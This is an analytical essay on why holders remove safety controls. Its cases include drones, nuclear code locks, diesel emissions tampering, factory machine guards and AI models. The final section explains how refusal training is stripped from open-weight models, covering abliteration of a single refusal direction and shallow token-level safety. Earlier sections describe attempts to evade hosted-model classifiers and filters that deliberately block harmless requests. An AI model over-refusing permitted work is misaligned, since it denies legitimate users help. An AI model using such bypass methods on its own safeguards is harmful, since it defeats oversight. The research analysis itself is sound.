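The Zaporizhzhia case suggests that investigators can tell from the wreckage of some drones that they attacked without human approval, since readable targeting code and the lack of a radio link are decent evidence. But an army that expected its drones to be examined could encrypt the code. And if a drone had both a radio and an automatic mode, the wreckage might not show which mode it had been in.

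A treaty could ban the capability regardless of the setting, just as Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon by its capability. But software for following a vehicle that an operator has marked probably has a lot in common with software for finding a vehicle unaided. A ban broad enough for inspectors to check might therefore also cover drones whose operators still approve each target and use software only for the final approach. Banning those drones would make the treaty harder to accept, because they are the best alternative an army has under jamming. A narrower ban would again depend on details of the code.

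A rule would still be useful. Officers would have to give unlawful orders to break it, and exporters would have to be careful about what they sold. Help Net Security's article also proposes an authority to investigate incidents, which could collect the kind of evidence Ukraine gathered from the wreckage. A rule would probably restrain an army least during a war it feared losing, when *b* is highest.

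### What the Geneva conference decided

States had a chance to start negotiating such a rule in November 2026, at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

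Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

The talks ran through the night of 20 November, and much of the argument was about wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed but not neutral account, since Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty. At around two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". It already left open whether the instrument would be binding, but Russia reportedly still objected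 to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

The states agreed to develop an instrument by consensus by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the process should determine which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which ones states can regulate instead. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might fall short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

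Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Russia and the United States could not veto a separate treaty, but either could decline to join, and its drone crews would remain as free to drop the approval step as they are now.

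## Controls whose key stays with someone else: nuclear weapons and hosted models

A drone crew can drop the approval step because it already has everything it needs to fly and strike. The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s with its nuclear weapons in Europe. It feared a Soviet armoured invasion but, for political reasons, could not keep enough troops there to stop one. It therefore stationed nuclear bombs, artillery shells and land mines with NATO forces, and assigned many of them to allied units. By law only the president could authorise their use, but the law did little to stop someone with physical access to a weapon from using it.

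The United States first fitted the weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links, because it had doubts about those allies, according to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004). American officials did not fully trust the French, Greece and Turkey hated each other, and the Soviet Union was extremely afraid of German access to nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, defines a permissive action link as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. An allied squadron could have the bomb at its own base but could not use it until somebody elsewhere released the code, so the president kept authority over its use.

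President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things that such a lock might do, in order of increasing technical difficulty. It might stop a single deranged individual, satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control, prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission during a crisis or battle, and make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it by force. Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably be decisive against the lone individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops, but could not fully achieve the last aim without further development.

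Wiesner costed five versions of the programme. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered only certain missiles in Turkey and Italy and some allied aircraft. Kennedy chose the broadest, which the White House estimated would cost about $23 million. It covered every nuclear weapon dispersed to NATO commands, including those of American units.

The memo also pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If necessary, the government could give it to the American officer who looked after the weapon in the field, and control would then be no tighter than before. A permissive action link therefore depends on keeping the code from the people who have the weapon.

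The armed forces strongly opposed the locks at first. They resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted and feared that a lock might stop a weapon from working when they needed it. Bellovin writes that the generals accepted the locks because they could then place weapons closer to the front. An unlocked nuclear shell near the West German border was a risk because Soviet troops might capture and use it, or a desperate junior officer might fire it without orders. The lock reduced *b*, the generals' gain from removing it, because it let them put weapons where they already wanted them.

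### Building the lock into the weapon

Bellovin, a computer scientist who has never held a security clearance, worked from published and declassified material and admits to knowing nothing definite about how the locks work, but the general principles are clearer. The lock has to interrupt something that every weapon of its type needs to detonate, so that nobody can simply leave the lock out. The secret that opens it must also stay outside the weapon, or a thief with enough time could take the weapon apart and find it.

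The Super aEgis II sentry gun differs on both counts, since it has a working automatic mode and its owner holds the password. Wiesner's memo recommended designing an improved lock into the electronics of all future nuclear weapons, so that locking them would always be an option. A supplier who adds a lock to a finished weapon usually leaves its holder with a weapon that would work without the lock.

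A limit on wrong attempts protects the code from guessing. Bellovin reports that recent codes have 6 or 12 digits and that a weapon permanently disables itself after too many errors. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so a thief who could try one every ten seconds, without limit, would find it in about 58 days on average. If the weapon allowed, say, ten attempts, the thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and failure would disable the weapon. The limit therefore adds the likely loss of the weapon to *c*, the cost of removal.

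Early permissive action links could be bypassed, though with difficulty, but Bellovin found no sign that the newest type can be. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, is more cautious and says that the locks "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts, which gives guards time to recover the weapon. Under the same manual, American units keep custody of weapons meant for allies until an order releases them, so the lock has never been the only protection. A downloaded AI model has no guards, and its holder can work on it for as long as they like.

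The locks also spread slowly. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still lacked them in 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, and half of the locks in service in 1981 were mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap. The United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, but the Soviets declined. They preferred to have people watch one another, and split control between the military, the KGB and a political officer.

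### Eight zeros and a bicycle key

Minuteman missiles stood in silos in the United States, where no ally could seize them. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on coded locks for the missiles until officials had considered a feasibility report. The missiles later got a coded launch control. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a campaigner against nuclear weapons, said the Air Force set the code to 00000000 and kept it there until 1977. By his account, the Air Force worried more about obstacles to a quick launch than about an unauthorised launch.

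Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military told Congress a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman. Blair (2015) disputed this with Air Force documents. A 1973 technical manual stated that the code switches would be at eight zeros under normal conditions. The launch checklist contained no step for entering another code, and Blair remembered that the zeros stayed in place during the firing procedure, which suggests that they were the enabling code and not just a resting position for the switches.

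The best evidence is the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. It describes a project to remove the enabling code from the launch centres so that they could no longer launch independently. Afterwards crews would need a code that arrived with the launch order. The command could hardly have removed a code that the crews did not have, so Blair is very probably right about the important point. The digits matter less than the dispute suggests, because a random number on the same panel would have given the crews the same power.

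However, Bellovin (2004) explains in *The secret code is 00000000* that the Minuteman code was not a permissive action link. Such a link is inside the weapon, whereas the code belonged to a system that controlled the launch vehicle. The all-zero code is therefore weak evidence of whether the locks in Europe worked, but it does show that an organisation can install a lock it dislikes and leave it open, and that outsiders may take decades to find out.

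The dislike was partly political. According to *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025), senior generals thought Kennedy too young, inexperienced and liberal, and took the order as an insult. But the lock on the domestic missiles was meant to restrain the launch crews, since senior officers had access to the code.

Blair and Bellovin explain the 1977 change differently. Bellovin credits Blair with alerting Congress, while Blair's reply emphasises money. Blair says the Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it proposed to let one crew member sleep on duty. That weakened the rule that two people must watch each other around nuclear weapons, and a real code compensated for this. Both explanations could be true. If Blair is right about the savings, the Air Force began using a real code when doing so became useful to it, much as the generals in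 Europe had accepted locks on their weapons in return for positions nearer the front.

Britain's air force had no coded lock on its nuclear bombs. Crews armed them by turning a bicycle lock key, and the bombs had no other built-in security until the last one left service in 1998, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2007), which cited an investigation by the BBC's *Newsnight*. British submarines could also launch their missiles without any central government control, by deliberate policy.

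No British crew ever set off a bomb without permission. Perhaps trained people, guards and discipline were enough to make the bicycle key safe, but a record without incidents is weak evidence about rare events. If the chance of misuse had been one in a thousand each year, there would still have been a 97% chance of 30 years without an incident, and a lock against that risk would very likely have looked useless.

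### One model under two names

A nuclear weapon's guard has the weapon but not the code, while a hosted AI model's customer has neither the weights nor control of the filters. In June 2026 Anthropic used this arrangement to sell one model with two levels of protection, releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted in Mythos.

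Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If they detect a request about hacking, or most requests about biology and chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. The classifiers also look for distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Fable's answers. Distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities in a copy that lacks the safeguards and is outside the supplier's control, even if no one else obtains the weights.

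Anthropic can lift each safeguard separately. It planned to give some biology researchers a version of Fable with the biology and chemistry filters removed and the cybersecurity filters still on. The vetted group for cybersecurity grew out of Project Glasswing, which began in April with about 50 partners. In June, Anthropic said it was adding about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

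A Fable customer cannot delete the classifiers, edit the weights or pass a modified copy to anyone else. The only option left is to word requests so that the classifiers miss them. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. Outside testers who did try spent over 1,000 hours without finding a method that worked universally, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually succeed.

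A successful attack would be worth less than one against a downloaded model, because every attempt passes through the supplier's computers. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks. The chance of getting caught, *p*, is therefore well above zero, and a customer who keeps trying may lose the account, which is similar to the limit on wrong codes. The supplier can also fix a weakness for all customers at once. This is the opposite of the problem Biddle and colleagues described for films, where one person could break the protection for everyone.

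Vetting can fail because any approved organisation could leak access. If each of 200 organisations had a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. But Anthropic could close the account, leaving the attacker with only what the model had already produced. If somebody stole the weights, Anthropic could no longer cut off access, and Mythos would be as exposed as any openly released model.

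### Eighteen days offline

Three days after the launch, the US government showed that it could also make the supplier cut off access. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the order concerned a narrow way past the safeguards, and argued that the software flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too.

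Anthropic regained permission to serve Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June, and the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Tom's Hardware reports that a government testing centre first reviewed the safeguards, and that the standoff ended with a single new filter aimed at a technique Amazon researchers had flagged. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

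The episode is encouraging for anyone who worries about misuse. The government identified a weakness, the supplier withdrew the model within hours, and the repaired version replaced the old one everywhere, which could not have happened with gpt-oss-120b. But customers can also lose a tool overnight this way, because of a dispute in which they have no part.

Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* gives examples of what defenders could lose. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview, an earlier model for vetted users, to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which it then fixed. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, tested Mythos on critical parts of its code. Dozens of security experts and executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued that blocking allies from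 the best defensive tools would hurt American security, because attackers can enter American systems through a weaker partner abroad. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey feared that foreign customers would switch from US companies to Chinese ones.

Woodward's concern seems the more lasting one. Most software flaws last much longer than eighteen days, and the order did not name Mythos Preview, the model behind Mozilla's result. But a bank or hospital abroad must now consider, when choosing a supplier, that the US government may withdraw the product. If it chooses a downloadable model for that reason, the supplier's filters no longer protect anyone from what it does.

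### Refusals that stop the wrong people

The filters also hinder defenders when the service is running normally. Security professionals routinely test a company's defences by attacking them, which looks much like a real attack. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and with what permission, which a classifier usually cannot tell from a request. Fable's filters therefore aim to block penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. They also block many safer requests as a "safety margin", which Anthropic deliberately made larger than for its earlier models.

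In Anthropic's early data, the filters intervened in under 5% of sessions. As with Patriot's false alarms, most of these interventions may still affect harmless users, who are the majority. If the filters intervene in 4% of sessions and one session in 1,000 is malicious, at least 97.5% of the interventions affect people who meant no harm. But a false alarm from the filters usually only means that the user gets an answer from a weaker model.

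Vetting users is the obvious remedy, because the provider can then rely on what it knows about the person instead of guessing about the request, but it takes time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a more standardised way for vetted users to get Mythos 5 but had no clear timeline. Becoming a trusted partner may be easy for a large technology firm but not for a freelance security researcher or a small hospital, and these smaller users will probably still face attacks while they wait.

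### A customer that wanted the restriction gone

The US defence department faced a different kind of restriction. Anthropic's terms for supplying its Claude models ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic accept any lawful use.

Dario Amodei refused on Anthropic's behalf in a public statement on 26 February. He supported partially autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine, but said AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous ones. The department replied that it did not want to use AI in that way, but it objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces may lawfully do.

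That objection has some merit. Elected governments are accountable for their wars in a way that software companies are not, and a supplier that can forbid one use could later forbid a more defensible one. But a supplier is normally free to decide what it sells, and "any lawful use" is a loose limit when Directive 3000.09 requires no approval step.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the company would be designated a supply-chain risk. That label could also keep military contractors from using Claude in their work for his department. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend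 a related designation under a separate law while it considered the case.

In the court papers, an Anthropic executive declared that the company could not alter or shut down Claude once it was running inside the department's classified systems, which complicates the idea that the supplier held the key. There, the restriction depended on the contract, the refusals trained into the model, and Anthropic's power to withhold later versions. Anthropic had much more control over Fable's public customers, because it could read their requests and end their access.

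The department could also use another supplier, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of Hegseth's announcement. An allied squadron in 1962, by contrast, had no other supplier of nuclear bombs. A restriction that one AI company refuses to lift will bind a determined buyer only until a comparable model is available on less restrictive terms.

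## How often owners disable machine guards and diesel emissions controls

A defence ministry that changes AI suppliers to escape a restriction is unusually determined. Judging how unusual requires knowing how many holders remove a control when they can, and there are hardly any counts for weapons or AI models. German accident insurers have tried to measure removal on factory machines, and American pollution regulators have tried to measure it on diesel pickup trucks.

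### Guards on German factory machines

The guard on a press or milling machine often has an interlock that stops the machine when somebody opens the guard. Defeating the interlock means making the machine run anyway. In 2004, researchers for the German accident insurers asked people who knew metalworking factories how common this was. They collected 940 questionnaires, about 65% from inspectors and safety specialists and the rest from other people on training courses. On average, respondents estimated that nearly 37% of protective devices were defeated, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, 2006).

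The 37% figure is an average of informed guesses. The researchers decided against a full count because inspecting some 133,000 metalworking firms would have taken the insurers years. Safety specialists who worked for the firms estimated just under a third. They may have known their factories better than the inspectors did, or been less willing to admit to a problem.

The researchers also examined 202 actual cases of defeated protective devices that inspectors had noticed or staff had pointed out. Defeating the device had taken about 12 minutes on average, and in about nine cases out of ten somebody could have undone it quickly. But when workers had defeated a guard for a particular task, such as setting up the machine, they left it that way for normal running in 69% of cases. Most of the machines were modern, with 58% built in 1995 or later.

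Most of the reasons were about getting the work done. In the larger survey, 43% of the explanations were about working faster, coping with time pressure or raising output. Operators in the 202 cases also wanted a better view of the work, and about 9% said they could not do the job with the guard working. Management tolerated the practice in almost 60% of these cases, and in 19 the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to do it.

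The link to accidents is plausible but poorly measured. The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, but the researchers did not blame these on the defeated guards alone, and they had no matching group of intact machines for comparison. The survey respondents attributed just under a quarter of accidents to defeated guards. The insurers had recorded about 677,000 non-fatal machine accidents over four years, so a quarter would be about 42,000 a year. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) puts the figure at about 10,000 injuries a year. Factories may have become safer in between, but a fourfold gap suggests that nobody knows the number with any precision.

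A second survey, between 2020 and 2022, drew 839 responses from many industries. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, the respondents estimated that workers had defeated a safeguard on 27.2% of all machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. In wood and metalworking, the nearest match to the first study, the estimate was 39.6%, so the lower overall figure does not show an improvement on the earlier 37%. However, 57% of respondents believed that the practice had become rarer over the previous decade.

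The two surveys also used different units, protective devices in the first and machines in the second. If each machine has three guards, and each guard has an independent 15% chance of being defeated, about 39% of machines will have at least one defeated guard. The share of defeated guards in metalworking could therefore have fallen by more than half since 2004, or barely changed.

### Designing away the reason to defeat a guard

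*Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022), an article written with insurers, mostly attributes defeated guards to the machines rather than to workers' lack of discipline. If a guard makes it difficult or impossible to clear a fault or clean a part, whoever has to do that job has a strong incentive to defeat it.

The international standard for these interlocks, ISO 14119, is similar in approach. Its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), gives designers guidance on making defeat "in a reasonably foreseeable manner" less likely, and includes a clause on the motivation to defeat. According to an amendment to an earlier edition, ISO (2007), designers should use a risk assessment to estimate how likely someone is to try to defeat the interlock and how dangerous success would be, then choose protective measures to match. The amendment adds that an alternative operating mode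 can remove the temptation altogether. In a later draft, ISO (2021), the clause covers the design of the whole system first, then additional measures such as limiting the reproduction of keys. DGUV also offers designers a matrix for assessing the incentive to defeat an interlock.

In the condition for removal, a better operating mode lowers *b*, the holder's gain, while a lock that is harder to defeat raises *c*, the effort of removal. Suppose a machine jams 12 times a shift and the guard adds a minute to clearing each jam. A worker who spends 12 minutes defeating the guard recovers that time within one shift. If defeating it took an hour, the worker would still recover the time by the end of the fifth shift. If the designer instead adds a slow mode that lets the worker clear a jam safely and as quickly as without the guard, defeating the guard saves no time.

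The second survey gives this approach some support. About 45% of respondents said workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers. These devices stop the machine when someone reaches in, and workers generally find them less of a hindrance. Light barriers may also be harder to defeat, so convenience might not explain the whole difference. Designers still had much to improve in 2004, since 30 to 40% of the machines where workers had defeated a guard for setting up or automatic running offered no safe alternative for that work.

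### Half a million pickup trucks

Modern diesel pickups have filters, catalysts and software that reduce soot and smog-forming nitrogen oxides. Removing these controls is illegal in the United States, but the Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimated that owners of more than 550,000 large pickups did so between 2009 and 2019. According to DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020), the report was apparently the first attempt anywhere to measure the scale of such tampering.

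The agency used sales records from its investigations. A truck will rarely run without its emissions hardware unless someone also changes its software, and sellers generally restricted each copy of the replacement software to one vehicle. The agency therefore counted one truck for each copy sold, which gave 352,109. For some products it had records only from distributors. It assumed that these covered 25%, 50% or 75% of sales, depending on how many other distributors offered the product, and scaled them up accordingly. This raised the total to 557,478, so about 37% of the headline figure depends on those assumed percentages.

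The total equals about 15% of the diesel pickups of that size, model year 2003 or later, that were registered in 2016. Confirmed sales alone equal 9%. The agency stressed that neither figure is an estimate of how common removal is nationally. It had no data for 12 known products, could not count sellers it had not investigated, and left out trucks that had lost only some of their controls. But some buyers may never have installed the products, and some of the trucks were too new to be on the 2016 register.

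The agency estimated the pollution by multiplying each truck's extra emissions per mile by the distance it would probably still travel. The total was about 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 5,000 tons of soot and other particles over the trucks' remaining lives, or roughly one ton of nitrogen oxides per truck. In tests, trucks without controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide as intact ones. The agency compared the extra pollution to adding more than 9 million legal trucks to the roads, though only about 5.8 million diesel pickups of that size were registered in 2016. Even if only 15% of owners remove the controls, their trucks can therefore account for most of the nitrogen oxides that diesel pickups of this size emit.

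### What owners paid and what they gained

Reichley (2026) reports in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* that one business charged up to $4,500 per truck to disable the monitoring software remotely. Though high for a small modification, that fee is small compared with the price of a new truck. However, removing the exhaust gas recirculation system can cost more than replacing it, according to Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won’t pursue jail time for diesel deleting*.

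The EPA says that some owners want to avoid the cost and time of maintaining the controls, while others want more power, better fuel economy or a customised truck. It doesn't estimate the dollar value of these gains. For example, a pickup driven 15,000 miles a year at 15 miles per gallon uses 1,000 gallons of fuel, which costs $4,000 at $4 a gallon. If removing the controls cost $4,500 and cut fuel use by 5%, the owner would save $200 a year and take more than 22 years to recover the cost. An owner who removed them instead of paying for a $5,000 repair would save $500 immediately.

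Many of the pardoned mechanics described below said they had been helping people who could not afford such repairs, which is surely true of some customers. But about half of the removals in the EPA's data happened by the time the truck was three years old, which seems early for so many expensive failures. Many customers probably wanted more power, or expected the emissions controls to fail and had them removed beforehand.

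### Penalties for sellers, and their retreat

In 2020, federal law allowed a civil penalty of up to $4,819 for an individual who tampered with a truck, and ten times that for a manufacturer or dealer. The EPA pursued the businesses and largely left individual owners to the states. It made stopping the tampering trade a national priority for the fiscal years 2020 to 2023 and completed 189 cases with over $61 million in penalties, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). Only 17 of the cases were criminal, and they led to a total of 54 months of imprisonment.

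For a large seller, the penalty per device could be small. Guillén (2026), in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*, describes a North Carolina man connected to the sale or installation of more than 250,000 devices. The civil penalty and criminal fines in that case totaled $10 million, or at most $40 per device. The maximum civil penalty for that many devices would have been about $1.2 billion at the 2020 rate. Another seller, who kept selling devices after the EPA warned him in 2015, sold over 14,000 in all and spent a year in prison.

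The campaign clearly made the trade riskier and more expensive. It is harder to tell whether it kept controls on trucks, because the EPA's count stops in 2019, about when the campaign began. Removals might have fallen when some sellers closed, or those sellers' customers might have gone elsewhere.

Enforcement then weakened quickly. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison. In January 2026, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*, the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop pending criminal cases and bring no new ones. The order affected more than a dozen cases and possibly over 20 investigations, and the EPA ended its own criminal work on emissions software. The department cited fairness and the best use of its resources. It also relied on an untested argument, rejected by the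 EPA's career lawyers, that tampering with a truck's diagnostic software is only a civil offence.

In March a court ended a large parts seller's probation early and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley (2026), the seller's law firm. In July Trump pardoned nine more people, including the North Carolina man with the 250,000 devices.

The June presidential memorandum *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix* changed less than its publicity suggested. It tells the EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to the original configuration. Stripping out emissions controls does the opposite. *Freedom to Fix* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, concludes that the memorandum and the EPA's guidance add little to existing policy. Civil penalties remain available, many states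 have their own bans, and a later administration could prosecute violations up to five years old.

An EPA proposal from July 2026 could matter more, because it concerns the interlock itself. Many diesel engines need a fluid that helps the catalyst break down nitrogen oxides, and the truck's software cuts engine power if the fluid runs out. The proposal would end these power cuts, which Wolfe (2026), in *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*, calls troublesome. A driver could then leave the tank empty without buying a removal kit. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), which several environmental groups signed, argues that this would encourage tampering and leave no real backstop. The groups calculate that if only 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, they would emit an extra 2.4 to 4.3 million tons of nitrogen oxides by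 2055. The 2% is an assumption, and ending the power cuts might also remove one reason for stripping out the whole system. Still, running without the fluid would become much easier, so the number of trucks doing so seems unlikely to fall.

### Why most owners left the controls in place

Removal was common in both fields, but most owners seem to have kept their guards and emissions controls. That conclusion is fairly safe even though the data are rough. The EPA would have had to miss more than two thirds of the removals for half of the 3.8 million newer pickups to have lost their controls.

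Fear of the law cannot account for much of this on its own. Individual truck owners had little reason to expect a federal penalty. If one in a thousand had paid the 2020 maximum, the expected cost would have been about $5. The same federal law applied everywhere, yet the EPA's estimates of removal range from about 14% of newer pickups in Maryland to 26% in North Dakota. State enforcement and the kind of work people do with their trucks may each explain part of that gap. The law probably did more by keeping ordinary dealers out of the business, so owners had to find a specialist. If removals rise sharply now that prosecutors have withdrawn, the threat to sellers mattered more than it appears from the earlier figures.

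In factories, the second German survey allows a rough test of whether enforcement matters. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards where managers tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9% where managers did not. Supervision seems to matter, although firms that tolerate the practice may also have worse machines. Even in the tolerant firms, about two thirds of machines had all their safeguards working, and fear of managers is a poor explanation for this.

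Fear of losing the warranty also explains only part of why owners leave the controls in place. It probably leads some to wait until a truck is about three years old, as Green Car Reports' *Illegal emissions tampering on diesel trucks is rampant* suggests. But if it were all that held the other owners back, many more should have removed the controls from older trucks, once the warranties had ended. Over 85% of the removals that the EPA recorded had happened by the time the truck was eight years old.

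Inertia probably keeps some truck owners from removing emissions controls, since they have to find a seller and pay. It is a less convincing explanation for why workers leave a machine guard in place when it takes 12 minutes to defeat. Inertia can also keep guards disabled, since workers who had defeated a guard for one task usually left it defeated afterwards.

The most likely main reason most holders left their controls in place is that they had little to gain by removing them. Workers defeated the guards that got in their way and mostly left the others alone. A truck owner whose emissions system works would pay a lot to remove it, for a modest saving or some extra power. This explanation fits both fields better than the others, but neither study's researchers asked people who had left a control in place why they did.

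### Why the percentages do not transfer

The rates of 15% and 37% don't reliably predict how often holders will remove controls from sentry guns or AI models. Both rates depend on what the holder gains by removing the control, and the gain from a faster drill has no fixed relation to the gain from a faster gun. An army's need for speed also varies more from year to year than a factory's need to clear jams.

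The holders' aims differ too. Truck owners and workers disable controls to save time or money and do not want the smog or injuries that can result, so a better design can remove their motive. Somebody who wants an AI model to help with an attack wants what the control prevents, so a more convenient design will not satisfy them.

Removing emissions controls from diesel trucks resembles removing safeguards from open-weight models in one respect, because a few skilled companies wrote the software and hundreds of thousands of people used it. But the sellers charged for every copy and usually tied it to one vehicle, so each removal cost the owner money and left a sales record. The EPA used those records to count the trucks and find the sellers. People can share an altered model, by contrast, for free and without leaving a sales record.

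## Refusal training in open-weight models, from Llama 2 to GLM-5.3

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $4,400 in 2026 to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Truck owners paid a similar amount, up to $4,500, to have the emissions software on one vehicle disabled. Removing refusals from the smaller models of 2023 and 2024 had cost less than $200, and in one case less than fifty cents.

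### Why refusals come off so easily

Nearly all of a language model's knowledge comes from a long first stage of training, in which it is trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Refusal training comes afterwards and uses far less data. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open-weight models, describes the company's process. Meta gathered hostile requests, paired them with safe answers and trained the model to imitate those answers. It then used a second model to score answers for safety, and adjusted the first model to produce answers that scored higher. It also put a reminder to be safe and responsible in front of some requests, then trained the model to give the resulting answers without the reminder.

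Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests but leaves most of its knowledge of chemistry or computer code intact, so a holder who removes the refusals does not have to teach the model anything new.

The change in behaviour is also shallow. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) showed that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens. It makes the model much more likely to open with something like "I cannot", and a refusal follows naturally from that opening. The training has much less effect later in the answer, so a model that has begun to comply will usually continue.

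Suppose a model partway through a harmful answer has a 0.1% chance at each token of breaking off and refusing. Over 200 tokens, it would do so about 18% of the time. With a 1% chance, it would do so about 87% of the time. Even a tendency this weak would therefore stop most harmful answers of that length if it lasted throughout.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports progress towards deeper refusals. The researchers trained models in stages and measured how strongly the training suppressed unsafe text at each position in an answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the suppression was on average 2.7 times as strong as with a standard method. That should help most with hosted models, whose users can only manipulate the conversation. Someone with the weights can still train away a deep refusal, although it might take more work. Other researchers have tried to make it much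 harder.

Refusals also depend on a small part of a model's internal state. While a model processes a request, that state is a set of long lists of numbers, and researchers can treat a pattern across the numbers as a direction in space. The 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found one such direction for refusal in each model it examined. Suppressing it largely stopped the model from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

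If the internal state has, say, 8,000 numbers, a single direction is only one of 8,000 independent directions, which helps explain why a holder can remove the refusals and leave nearly everything else unchanged. Editing the weights to do this, without retraining the model, is called abliteration.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compared 11 groups of refusals and found that their directions differed. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear requests or of tasks beyond the model's abilities. All the groups still shared a common core, and pushing a model along any of the directions had much the same effect. Some components of refusal remained after the researchers suppressed a direction, so a simple edit may leave a few refusals.

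There is also some direct evidence that a model can stop refusing and still recognise harmful requests. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate internal signals for the harmfulness of a request and for refusing it. The harmfulness signal could persist when a cleverly worded request suppressed the refusal signal. The same probably holds after a holder edits the weights, though that is an inference from a different kind of attack.

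### From ten examples to a 45-minute job

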